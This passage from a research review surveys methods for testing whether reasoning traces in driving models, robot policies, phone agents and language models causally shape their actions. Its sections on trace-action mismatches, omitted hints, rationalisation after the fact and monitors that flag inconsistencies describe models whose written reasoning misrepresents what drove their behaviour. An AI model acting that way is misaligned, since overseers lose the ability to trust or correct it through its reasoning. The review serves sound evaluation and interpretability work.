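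The scoring counts every pedestrian within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. NVIDIA trains the model to cite only what affects the decision, so a low score partly reflects that training. The 94 outputs that didn't mention a nearby pedestrian, a third of those with obstacle labels, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of those pedestrians may have mattered to the decision, but the count doesn't show how many. Only 8.9% of outputs named a road user that wasn't there.

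Agreement between trace and path averaged 48.3%. Traces about keeping the lane or nudging sideways always passed, and those about slowing down passed 69.0% of the time. In 37.9% of the cases with traces about stopping, the car continued. But a path passed the stop test only if its final speed was below half a metre per second. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared is still moving at 1.1 metres per second when the 6.4-second path ends, so it would count as continuing. Some of the 37.9% may be cars that were still braking to a stop.

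The 48.3% average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Mayumu and colleagues list 78 mismatches, about a quarter of the 300 outputs, and every manoeuvre they report separately scores above 60%. Something else must also have lowered the average, perhaps traces in which the keyword search found no manoeuvre to check. The average therefore does not show that half the time the car does something other than what it wrote.

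### Judging by hand

In Yu, Feng and Elbaum's *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), human annotators compared the reasoning trace with the driving path in 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5. They first judged each trace without looking at the path. A third of the traces were unreliable, mostly because they cited something that the camera images didn't support. Of the 52 traces about following the car ahead, 40 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

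Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 came with a path that contradicted the stated manoeuvre or left it out. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore worth detecting even if nobody knows what caused it. The rates don't describe ordinary driving, though, because the researchers chose scenes for variety. Another limitation is that one annotator labelled most of the pairs alone.

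Yu and colleagues then tried to automate the comparison with a rule-based monitor that matched phrases to thresholds, much like the method of Mayumu and colleagues. The monitor raised 22 alarms on the 100 reliable traces, which is close to the true number of mismatches, but only nine of the alarms were correct. An overall consistency rate can therefore be roughly accurate even when most of the individual alarms are wrong.

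A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better. Given the trace and the raw path coordinates, it found 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. When the prompt also included the car's position relative to its lane, it found 21 and raised four false alarms. The information it had lacked was mostly about the road. In one case, the instruction in the trace was to nudge left around a bin, and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The lane curved right, and the car had moved left within it, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of centre.

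Several kinds of apparent contradiction have innocent explanations:

| Trace | Measured motion | Why the two may agree | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down" | Steady crawl | The car has already slowed and the trace repeats the reason | Speed over the preceding seconds |
| "Stop" | Still moving when the path ends | Braking takes longer than the path lasts | Deceleration and distance to the stopping point |
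| "Stop" | 0.02 to 0.06 metres per second | A stationary car's planned path creeps slightly | A tolerance around zero |
| "Nudge left" | Ends far to the right | The lane curves right | A lane map |
| "Keep distance" | Speeds up from 9.26 to 10.21 metres per second | The gap to the car ahead may still be adequate | The other car's position |

The last three come from Yu and colleagues' error analysis. The steady crawl is the pattern described earlier from Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Alpamayo 1.5.

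### High agreement with little influence

Better measurement would fix these false alarms but would not show whether the text influences the action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured agreement and influence in the same models. To measure agreement, they took traces that stated a move to the left or right and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. To measure influence, they edited the trace and calculated how far the path moved on average, minus the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. Three of their edits changed the stated decision, and another deleted the text. The table gives results on the same set of recorded drives.

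| Model | Stated side matches path | Path shift when the decision changes | Path shift when the trace is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.04 to 0.26 m | 0.67 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.07 to 0.48 m | 0.22 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.48 to 0.64 m | under 0.01 m |

AutoVLA, a driving model that writes structured reasoning and then generates its path as a series of action tokens, had the highest agreement between its reasoning and its driving. But changing its stated decision moved its path less than deleting the text did. Alpamayo 1.5 had the lowest agreement and responded most to changes in meaning. Ranking the three models by agreement would therefore put them in the wrong order for causal influence. ORION also shows that agreement doesn't establish causal influence, since its traces matched its driving without influencing it.

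AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine the direction of both its text and its path. Its trace would then be a by-product of the kind M2 produces.

The figures for the Alpamayo models are probably too low. Manalu and colleagues appear to measure the end of the path from the car's initial heading, the same measurement that made the nudge around the bin look wrong. A bend in the road can move the car by several metres, which can hide a nudge of about one metre. But bends are unlikely to explain all of the mismatch between words and actions. The typical end points of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by only 0.01 metres, and the difference would probably be larger if the model had carried out most of its stated nudges.

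### Software agents that write one step and take another

For an agent that operates a phone, comparing words with actions looks easier, because "tap Confirm" names a single action. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested three families of such agents on three sets of recorded phone tasks. For every step they compared the correct action with the action the agent took and with the action its trace implied, which gives four possible results:

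| | Agent acts correctly | Agent acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Trace implies the correct action | Ideal | Execution gap |
| Trace implies another action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps. Larger models had smaller gaps overall, but sizeable execution gaps remained even in the largest.

An execution gap does not necessarily mean that the agent ignored its reasoning. If the agent writes that it will tap Confirm but taps beside the button, it may have followed its reasoning and aimed badly. The two gaps also miss some cases where the action contradicts the reasoning. If the correct action is Confirm but the agent writes Cancel and taps Back, the step counts as "both wrong".

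Deciding which action a trace implies is also difficult. For this, Dong and colleagues use AgentCPM-GUI, an 8-billion-parameter phone agent that is also one of the agents they test. It needs the screen as well as the trace, because "click the button below" means nothing without the screen. But an evaluator given the screen can sometimes work out the correct action while ignoring the trace, as M2 does. It would then match some wrong traces to the correct action, which would inflate execution gaps and hide reasoning gaps. As defined, the evaluator does not receive the user's instruction, so this can happen only when the screen or the history makes the next step fairly obvious.

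The evaluator mostly agreed with human annotators on a sample of 1,800 steps, but this check has two weaknesses. The annotators could see the correct action while they judged the trace, and the researchers discarded the steps on which annotators disagreed, which probably had the most ambiguous reasoning.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 language models on a game with several buttons, each with a different unknown average payout. To do well, a player must try enough buttons to find the best one. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the greedy option, the best-paying button they had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

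Even so, writing out their reasoning affected how these models played. With ten buttons and 50 turns, all three sizes of model tried only about a quarter of the buttons when they answered without reasoning. When they reasoned first, the two larger models tried 65%. So reasoning can change an agent's overall behaviour even if its conclusion often doesn't determine the next action.

### The same road with and without the obstacle

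Changing the scene is an intervention, unlike comparing recorded outputs, but the tester changes only the observation, and the model then writes a new trace. In the braking example, a tester could erase the obstacle from the camera image and run all three policies again.

| Test | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace matches the scene, before and after | always | always | always |
| Action matches the trace, before and after | always | always | always |
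| Fall in braking rate when the obstacle disappears | 100 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Fall in braking rate when the obstacle disappears but the old trace, "brake", stays | 0 | 100 points | 70 points |

The ordinary scene-change test measures only the total effect of the scene, so all three policies pass it. M1 responds to the new scene through its new trace, while M2 responds directly to the image. To tell the policies apart, the tester has to change the image but keep the old trace, as in the last row, which again requires access to the step between writing and acting.

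A scene change is more informative when only one of the two outputs changes. If the action changes but the trace does not, and the tester has ruled out random variation, the scene must be affecting the action without going through the words. This is evidence against a policy like M1. If the decision stated in the trace changes but the action does not, the action is not following the text in that scene. If neither changes, the model may have missed the scene change, or the change may not have mattered.

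Testers therefore need to know which objects should matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible objects in a scene into three groups. An object is *active* if removing it would change what the car is doing now, like a green light that lets it proceed. It is *dormant* if it has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian at the kerb. Anything else, such as a parked car well out of the way, is a *distractor*. Removing a distractor is a good control because it should change neither the driving decision nor the path.

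Chembu and colleagues' benchmark describes changes to a scene in words instead of altering the images. For example, a model might have to say whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red, and then give the path it would have taken. Across the 13 models they tested, accuracy on the questions did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the paths. Many paths shifted too much in response to the stated change or did not shift at all. This is weak evidence about any single model's trace, partly because 791 of the 1,000 reference paths show how the past would have gone differently, and driving models normally predict only the future. Chembu and colleagues treat those cases as a stress test.

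### Erasing and adding objects

Manalu and colleagues erased an object that the model's trace had given as a reason, along with its shadows and reflections, from every camera view. They then had the model write a new trace and plan again. They produced edited scenes for 425 model-object pairs. In the scenes they evaluated, the new traces never treated the erased object as still present.

The paths did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left of its lane. After the researchers erased the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. The researchers don't report how often such cases occurred.

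An unchanged path doesn't always show that the original reason was false. Under NVIDIA's labelling rules, a model queuing at a red light should cite the car in front as its reason for stopping. If a tester erases that car, the model should still stop because the light is red, even though the car was also a sufficient reason to stop.

Foutter and colleagues added objects instead. The cyclist scene described earlier was one of 66 into which they had Gemini 3.1 Pro paint hazards, including fires and oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane. Gemini then judged whether the trace responded appropriately, whether the path did, and whether the two responses belonged together. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

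| Policy | Trace responded | Path responded | Joint response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a consistency critic | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained on path error alone | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

Alpamayo 1.5's percentages fit 65 scenes better than 66, so one output may be missing. Foutter and colleagues report that their critic-trained policy was 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5. That is a difference of two scenes, which is too small to rank the policies, and one AI model both created the hazards and judged the responses. If the critic-trained policy's text and path had responded independently, both would have responded in about four scenes by chance, close to the five that Gemini counted.

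The separate counts are more informative. The critic-trained policy's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes and its trace in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path did so when the trace did not. Unless the car would have slowed or swerved in those scenes anyway, the hazard affected the path without going through the trace. All the policies' low scores may be partly due to the AI-generated images, since Foutter and colleagues note that none of the models had trained on such images.

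### One burger remaining

Scene changes can also reveal a fault that trace substitution would miss. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot packs a fast-food order. Every training episode started with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger and then the fries. So whenever one burger was left on the table, the next step was to pack the fries.

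At test time, the researchers put out only one burger and kept the instruction the same. The robot policies skipped the burger and reached for the fries. They had learned to recognise a stage of the task by the number of burgers left, rather than by tracking what they had done. Before a related test, the policies had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. When asked to pack fries and then a drink, the three policies succeeded in 5%, 15% and 0% of attempts, and tended to start with the burger.

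This study covered only movements, but the same shortcut could affect a written trace. A labeller watching the training episodes would write something like "the burger is packed, now pack the fries" whenever one burger was left. A policy trained on those labels might write the same sentence at the start of the altered episode and then reach for the fries. Its words and actions would agree, and its action might depend on its words, as in M1, so that editing the trace would redirect the arm. The fault would lie in how the policy produced the trace from the image, so a tester would find it by changing the image.

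### Hints that the trace leaves out

Scene-change tests resemble an older experiment on language models, in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written justifications did not mention the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar omissions in models trained to reason at length.

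If adding a hint changes the answer, the hint is one of the answer's causes, and a trace that omits it is incomplete. Erasing objects from the scene tests for the opposite error, where the trace cites something that did not affect the action.

But a trace that leaves out a hint may still affect the answer. A model might read the hint, write a biased calculation that leads to (A), and then take its answer from that calculation. The trace would then fully mediate the hint's effect without mentioning the hint. A model could also mention the hint in a trace that had no effect on its answer.

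Results also vary greatly with the kind of hint, so a single overall rate of honesty about hints can be misleading. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time, but helpful hints less than 2% of the time.

Newer versions of these tests add pressure or images. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a simulated conversation partner keeps disputing a model's correct answer. Sometimes the model's reasoning stays factually correct throughout, but its answer changes to a wrong one. The pressure must therefore be affecting the answer other than through the facts in the reasoning.

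*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* applies the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. It adds a misleading caption or a wrong opening line of reasoning. Accuracy fell substantially in open models, and the reasoning often conflicted with the final answer even when that answer was right. Closed models were more robust. For action models, the closest equivalent of the caption would be a misleading sign or note in the camera view. If the action changed, the tester would check whether the trace mentioned the sign or note.

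### Noisy cameras

Testers can also degrade the whole image instead of changing one object. Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered Alpamayo-R1's front camera view, then classed a response as "faithful" if the trace and the path both changed. By that standard, 83.4% of 265 responses were faithful. M2 would pass this test too. A changed trace is also weak evidence here, because in 88 of the 100 scenes a new random seed alone had changed the explanation.

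The formal definition has a related problem. It treats a model as perfectly faithful if the conditional mutual information between trace and path, given the scene, is close to zero. M2 meets that standard. The earlier policy that picks its turn at a fork while writing fails it, even though its text determines its action.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran a much larger test of the same model. They applied eight kinds of noise, fog and lighting change to 1,996 driving scenes and compared each result with the result for the undisturbed scene. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

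Those distances are smaller than they sound, because the measure is defined as the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points of the path. Dividing by eight, the square root of 64, gives a typical displacement of about 2.7 metres per point with a changed explanation and 0.5 metres with an unchanged one. The researchers' 5-metre threshold for an unsafe change corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point.

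The two averages still differ by a factor of 5.3, so a changed explanation is a useful warning. With the 5-metre threshold, 83% of the warnings were correct, and they caught 65% of the large shifts. But the method compares each degraded image with a clean copy, and a car on the road would not have that copy.

The ratio doesn't show that the new explanation moved the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational and suggest that text and path may share internal representations of the scene. Differences in severity between the eight corruptions can't fully account for the ratio, because it was between 2.7 and 13.5 within each one. But the same corruption may hide a distant pedestrian in one image and nothing important in another. In a policy like M2, losing sight of the pedestrian would change both the trace and the path without either affecting the other.

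The trace may also affect the path through the random numbers the model draws. The researchers reset the random seed before each run. If the model draws random numbers first for its words and then for its path, a trace of a different length leaves different numbers for the path. The path could then change even if the part of the model that plans it did not use the text at all.

Darkening the images changed 39.0% of the explanations and moved 51.7% of the paths past the 5-metre threshold, but it raised the average error against the recorded drive by only 0.05 metres. Under the heaviest noise, even paths with unchanged explanations moved by an average of 8.6 metres on the original measure, so degraded vision affected the path without changing the words.

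Priyadershi and Frtunikj could test whether the changed words moved the path or only changed alongside it. They would rerun each degraded image with the trace from its clean copy and the same random numbers for the path. If the words had moved the path, it would return to where it was with the clean image; otherwise, it would stay where it was with the degraded one.

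## Testing inside the network

Editing a reasoning trace can show that the action depends on it, but not how the trace affects the action. Researchers who have the model's weights can measure the pathways inside the network that carry this effect, or block them.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for every image patch, every word and every step of the action it is computing. It updates these vectors layer by layer, and information moves between positions only through *attention*. At each layer, an action position receives a weighted sum:

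update = Σ (weight on position i) × (content of position i)

The attention weights are positive and add up to one, and the positions can belong to the image, the instruction or the trace. Puthumanaillam and colleagues adapted π0.5, a successor to the robot policy π0, so that the trace positions attend to the images and instruction, and a separate "action expert" attends to all three. Information from the image can therefore reach the action directly or through the trace positions, whose vectors may hold more than the words do. The vector for "grasp" could also carry the exact location of a mug. So the trace positions can influence the action even if the text of the trace does not.

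### Where the action component attends

The easiest internal test is to record the attention weights. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5 on three kinds of trace and compared where its action expert attended. With embodied chain-of-thought labels, and with labels that only name the current subtask, it attended mostly to the image and little to the text. With their own ARC traces, which connect the current situation to an intended effect and an action, it attended substantially more to the text, especially to the parts that make those connections.

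They treat this as "a diagnostic rather than proof", because each term in the sum is a weight multiplied by the content at that position. If an action position puts 60% of its weight on the trace, but the trace positions supply the same content for "brake" as for "road clear", rewriting the trace would change nothing. The content could also be image information that the trace positions had picked up. Even a small weight on one decisive word can change the action. Puthumanaillam and colleagues still conclude that the action expert uses information in the ARC traces, but the weights alone can't establish this.

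### Reading the decision before the trace

If the network has already settled on an action before it writes, its internal vectors may reveal this. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on those vectors. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a recipe for language models answering yes-or-no questions:

1. Record the vector at the last token before the reasoning starts.
2. Average these vectors over the training questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", and separately over those it answers "no".
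3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction.
4. For new questions, measure how closely the vector points in that direction, and check whether this predicts the eventual answer.

The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two studies from 2026 probe language-model agents that choose between actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a software tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Their predictions at that point matched their predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

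A probe can score well just because the prompt reveals the answer. In one of these benchmarks, the list of available tools can be empty, so a probe could predict "no call" by detecting the empty list. Mendi and Bent (2026) control for this in *Why2Speak* by comparing each probe with a classifier that uses only the input text. Their agent, based on the language model Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak.

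| Version of the agent | Moment of the probe | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | Before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasons first | After reasoning | 0.976 | – |
| Fine-tuned to decide directly | At the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The reasoning version shows almost no sign of a decision before it writes, while the directly trained version shows one as soon as it has processed the prompt. The same underlying model can therefore form a decision earlier or later, depending on how it is trained and run. Mendi and Bent also warn against judging probes by plain accuracy. Speaking is the correct choice only about 13% of the time, so a probe that always predicted silence would be about 87% accurate.

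Even a perfect early probe can't show that the trace is a by-product. Before M1 writes "brake", its vectors already represent the obstacle, which determines what it writes and therefore what it does. A probe would predict the braking of M1, M2 and M3 equally well. A decision that a probe can read only once the writing has begun is better evidence that the writing matters, though the network could have computed the decision during that time without using the text.

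The probe's position in the text also matters. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same point, just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate answer. One identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, while the other identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A probe placed just before a driving model writes "brake" might likewise detect the next word rather than a settled decision. With another model, task and type of probe, however, Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read than the next candidate.

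To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction that separates "call" from "no call" and added it to the network's vectors or subtracted it from them. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in the models' reasoning mode, while an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, but the altered one wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

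The researchers describe such reasoning as rationalising a decision already made. But they kept adding the direction while the model wrote, so the direction could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision. For one model and benchmark, pushing towards a tool call reversed 62% of decisions when the model wrote out reasoning and 29% when it did not. Reasoning would raise the rate if it passed on part of the effect, but it also gave the added direction more tokens to act on.

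A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its actions as it should. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into the path of vehicles in real driving scenes. The Alpamayo models recognised the pedestrians in their traces but mostly failed to avoid them. Another model, ReCogDrive, barely reacted at first, but learned to brake after the researchers retrained only its action head, the part that outputs the path. The vectors reaching the action head must therefore already have contained enough information about the obstacle.

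### Cutting a path

Researchers can test whether the network depends on a path by blocking it. In *attention knockout*, they set the chosen attention weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. To cut the link from trace to action, they must block attention from every action position to every trace position in every layer.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this for images and instructions in robot policies that produce no reasoning trace. The table gives π0.5's success rates on the four LIBERO suites, with each rate based on 200 episodes.

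| Blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Action to image | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Action to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Between image and text | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Between image and text, and action to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

On Goal, where the instruction is the only way to identify the task, blocking attention from the action to the text made no difference. But blocking attention between image and text cut success to 11.5%, so the instruction had reached the action through the image positions. With both routes blocked, success was 10.5%, about what a policy would score by always attempting the same one of the ten tasks. A trace could also reach the action indirectly, through other positions that attend to it before the action is computed, and blocking only the direct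 link would then understate its influence.

On Long, blocking two routes reduced performance less than blocking either one alone. Blocking a single route must therefore have done more than remove information. It probably left the action expert with text vectors unlike any it had received in training. Blocking only the instruction's own words lowered π0.5's score by an average of 1.3 points across the four suites, whereas blocking all text lowered it by 13.8. Most of that larger drop seems to have come from blocking the start marker and the newline around the instruction. Tests that block access to a trace should therefore also block access to a meaningless stretch of text as a control.

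Another test removes the path from reasoning to action during training. *TacitVLA* (2026) compares two robot models that learn to write the same reasoning from the same data. The action expert attends to the reasoning in one model but can't in the other. They perform equally well, so on these tasks the benefit of reasoning came from how training changed the shared network, not from the action expert's access to the text. The model with access may still have used the text, since the result shows only that a model could do as well without that access.

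Chembu and colleagues removed the trace from two driving models but kept the images and the car's recent motion, and the planned path hardly changed. It also changed little when they inserted traces calling for emergency braking, a turn or rapid acceleration. They call the reasoning "functionally decorative" and infer that these models produce it in parallel with the path. The evidence fits M2 well, but even in a model whose trace normally affects the path, a trace that conflicts with the road might have little effect.

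### Copying internal states between runs

*Activation patching* replaces vectors from one run with vectors from another. To test a trace, a researcher could save the vectors at its positions while a car approaches an obstacle, then copy them into a run on a clear road. The copied vectors also contain any information they took from the obstacle image. In trace substitution, the network instead recomputes the vectors from the new words and the clear-road image. If patching makes the car brake but inserting the same words does not, the trace positions affect the action through something other than the text.

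Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded π0.5 doing one task, then copied the vectors from its action positions into episodes with a different scene and task. The arm reproduced the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test on a physical arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The gripper still went to the old position in all 50 runs, closing on air or on whatever block was there. The copied vectors therefore held a movement tied to fixed coordinates rather than a plan for finding the object. But this result can't show whether a trace, an image or an instruction produced the movement, because replacing the vectors that compute the action is close to replacing the action itself.

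### When the test changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) combined text edits, patching and control over attention in a single task. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing. A typical trace for 111 + 435 contains the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". If someone changes the second 511 to 611, a model that calculates from the written number should continue with 641.

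On average, the model gave the result implied by the edit 39.3% of the time. In the last step, which only required copying the sum from the previous sentence, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. The researchers also let the model continue writing after an edit and classified 60 of the continuations by hand. In 44, it openly corrected the error, and in two it carried the error through to a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues count both as signs of real calculation, though they note that an open correction might also be a rationalisation. In eight, the model gave the right answer without acknowledging the error. In the remaining six, it added a step that made the error harmless, such as turning 252 + 175 into "252 + 500 - 325". These last 14 look like justifications of an answer the model already had.

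For the second addition, the result also depended on which layers Kang and colleagues patched. Patching the altered number into layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while patching it into earlier or later layers mostly left the original result. They suspected that the early layers detect the inconsistency and direct attention away from the altered number. To test this, they forced the network to use attention weights recorded from unedited problems.

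| Attention weights during the edited run | Result follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from other edited problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from unedited problems | 73.3% |

The middle row shows that fixing the weights was not enough by itself to raise the rate. The model probably calculates from the written number in ordinary runs and uses other information when the number looks wrong. If so, a plain text edit would understate how much the model normally depends on its trace. The evidence comes from one simple task, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly.

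Alpamayo 1.5 might do something similar. When a stopped car filled the lane, a false "road clear" in the trace had no effect on the model. It may never use its trace in that situation, or it may use a true trace and ignore a false one. Repeating the test with attention weights from an unedited approach to a stopped car would help show which.

### What to do when methods disagree

Some results seem to disagree only because the tests measure different things. An early probe can predict the action even though editing the trace changes that action, as with M1. Knocking out the trace can have no effect even when the network attends to it heavily, because the network may use the trace without needing it. Knockouts are therefore better evidence than attention weights of whether the model needs the trace.

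If plain edits have little effect but edits with fixed attention have a large one, a trace could be informative to read even though rewriting it is useless for controlling the robot. Anyone who wants to correct a robot by rewriting its trace needs the plain edit to work. The test with fixed attention should get more weight when the aim is only to learn whether an unedited trace helped produce the action, though fixing attention is also an artificial condition.

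Other disagreements come from missing controls. Mendi and Bent cut their agent's reasoning short, which changed many of its decisions. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so disrupting the format had an effect of its own. Compared with filler, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones. They conclude that the content has a modest but reliable influence, which they would have overestimated without the filler.

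### Hiding parts of the image

The visual path needs a matching test. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, repeatedly blurred random sets of image patches and measured how far π0.5's predicted action moved. Each patch's score is roughly

score = average of (action with blurring − original action)², over the trials that blurred the patch

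The researchers then calculated what share of the most influential patches lay in irrelevant areas such as the background. Across 41 tasks, each tested with five random seeds, task success tended to be lower when this share was larger (correlation −0.77). This was the strongest result among five cut-offs for "most influential", and it combines familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones, which are harder for other reasons too. When the researchers altered irrelevant areas, changes in the map of blurring scores correlated more strongly with changes in the action (0.64 to 0.78) than changes in the attention map did (0.49 to 0.64).

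The method takes about five seconds per camera frame, compared with 0.08 seconds for one ordinary prediction, so it suits analysis after the fact. It is also unreliable when several actions would be equally good, because blurring may just switch the policy from one of them to another.

π0.5 writes no trace in these tests. On a model that does, a tester should keep the original trace while blurring the image, so that the scores reflect only the direct effect.

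The image and text interventions should also be of similar size. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the paths of four driving models much less than blanking their cameras did. But a blank camera removes the road, the other cars and the lane markings. A fairer comparison would hide only a pedestrian in the image in one test, and delete only the mention of that pedestrian from the reasoning in the other.

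### Reasoning without words

Some action models reason in vectors, which nobody can read or rewrite by hand. *Unifying Perception and Action* (2025) describes a robot model that first writes a subtask in words, then generates internal tokens tied to how the scene should change. The robot model in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reasons without words. It produces at most two "thoughts", compresses each into 128 numbers and uses them to generate its movements. When there is no readable text, nearly all the evidence about whether the reasoning affects the action has to come from internal tests.

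Wu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. During training, a second copy of the model, with slowly updated weights, must predict the right action from the first copy's thoughts. But the second copy also receives the images and the instruction, so it could succeed without using the thoughts, just as M2 does not use its text. A version trained without explicit thoughts succeeded less often when the positions of objects or the task changed, which shows that the thoughts were useful in training. Finally, they plotted the thoughts as the robot worked. When someone threw the target socks from the left side to the right, the thoughts moved towards the pattern for socks on the right. Thoughts that were only a by-product would do the same, since they also come from the image. A more direct test would be to copy the thoughts from a run with socks on the right into one with socks on the left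 and see which way the arm reaches.

*LiLa-WAM* (2026) presents attention weights as part of its evidence about a robot model that also reasons in internal tokens. The model refines random noise into an action over several steps, and the action positions attend strongly to the reasoning tokens in the early steps. This would fit a model that uses its reasoning to choose the general movement and then refines the details, but attention weights have the same limits as evidence here as they do with text.

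Other models build on networks trained to generate video. Researchers can view a predicted frame, though changing one convincingly is harder than changing a sentence. Some of these models learn to predict video during training but skip that step when they act, so there is no frame to inspect. SimWAM, one of the models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, works this way. Making an inserted pedestrian visible to SimWAM raised its share of safe plans by at most 0.7 percentage points. The model may have failed to predict the collision, or it may have represented the danger internally without changing its path. A probe for the coming collision could help distinguish these explanations, and patching could then test whether that information affects the path.

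## What training on task success does to the reasoning

M1 acts on its trace and M2 acts on the image, but imitation gives them the same loss because the trace and the image hardly ever conflict in the recordings. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could distinguish them, since the model writes its own traces, some of them wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Yin and colleagues argue that this stage makes a robot's reasoning matter to its actions, but other studies have found that reasoning and actions match less closely as success rises. The result seems to depend mostly on whether following the trace is the policy's best way to succeed.

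### One score for every word

Most of the training runs discussed here use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

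Suppose a robot tries four times to turn on a stove and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every token of the first two attempts more probable and every token of the last two less probable. If all four attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

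An attempt's tokens include both words and movements, and GRPO gives them all the same value. If the robot wrote that the stove was on the left, then reached to the right and turned it on, training reinforces the false sentence along with the correct movement. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve the credit is called *credit assignment*, and GRPO does not do it within an attempt.

Over many attempts, undeserved credit cancels out. Suppose success doesn't depend on the trace, and the robot writes "the knob is stiff" half the time and "the knob is loose" the other half. In a typical group of four, one "stiff" attempt succeeds and one fails, so the two adjustments to that sentence cancel. The same goes for "loose". In general:

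expected update to the trace = E[advantage × ∇ log P(trace | observation)] = E[advantage] × E[∇ log P(trace | observation)] = 0

Here E is the average over attempts, and ∇ log P is the change to the network that would make the trace more probable. The average splits into two factors because the advantage doesn't depend on the trace. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to one, so making some more probable makes others less probable.

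Even when the expected update is zero, the text can change by chance. If both successes happened to come after "stiff", the updates from all four attempts would make the policy write that sentence more often. Yin and colleagues limit this drift with a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model and a small reward for correct formatting. These keep the text looking like reasoning, but neither makes the action depend on it.

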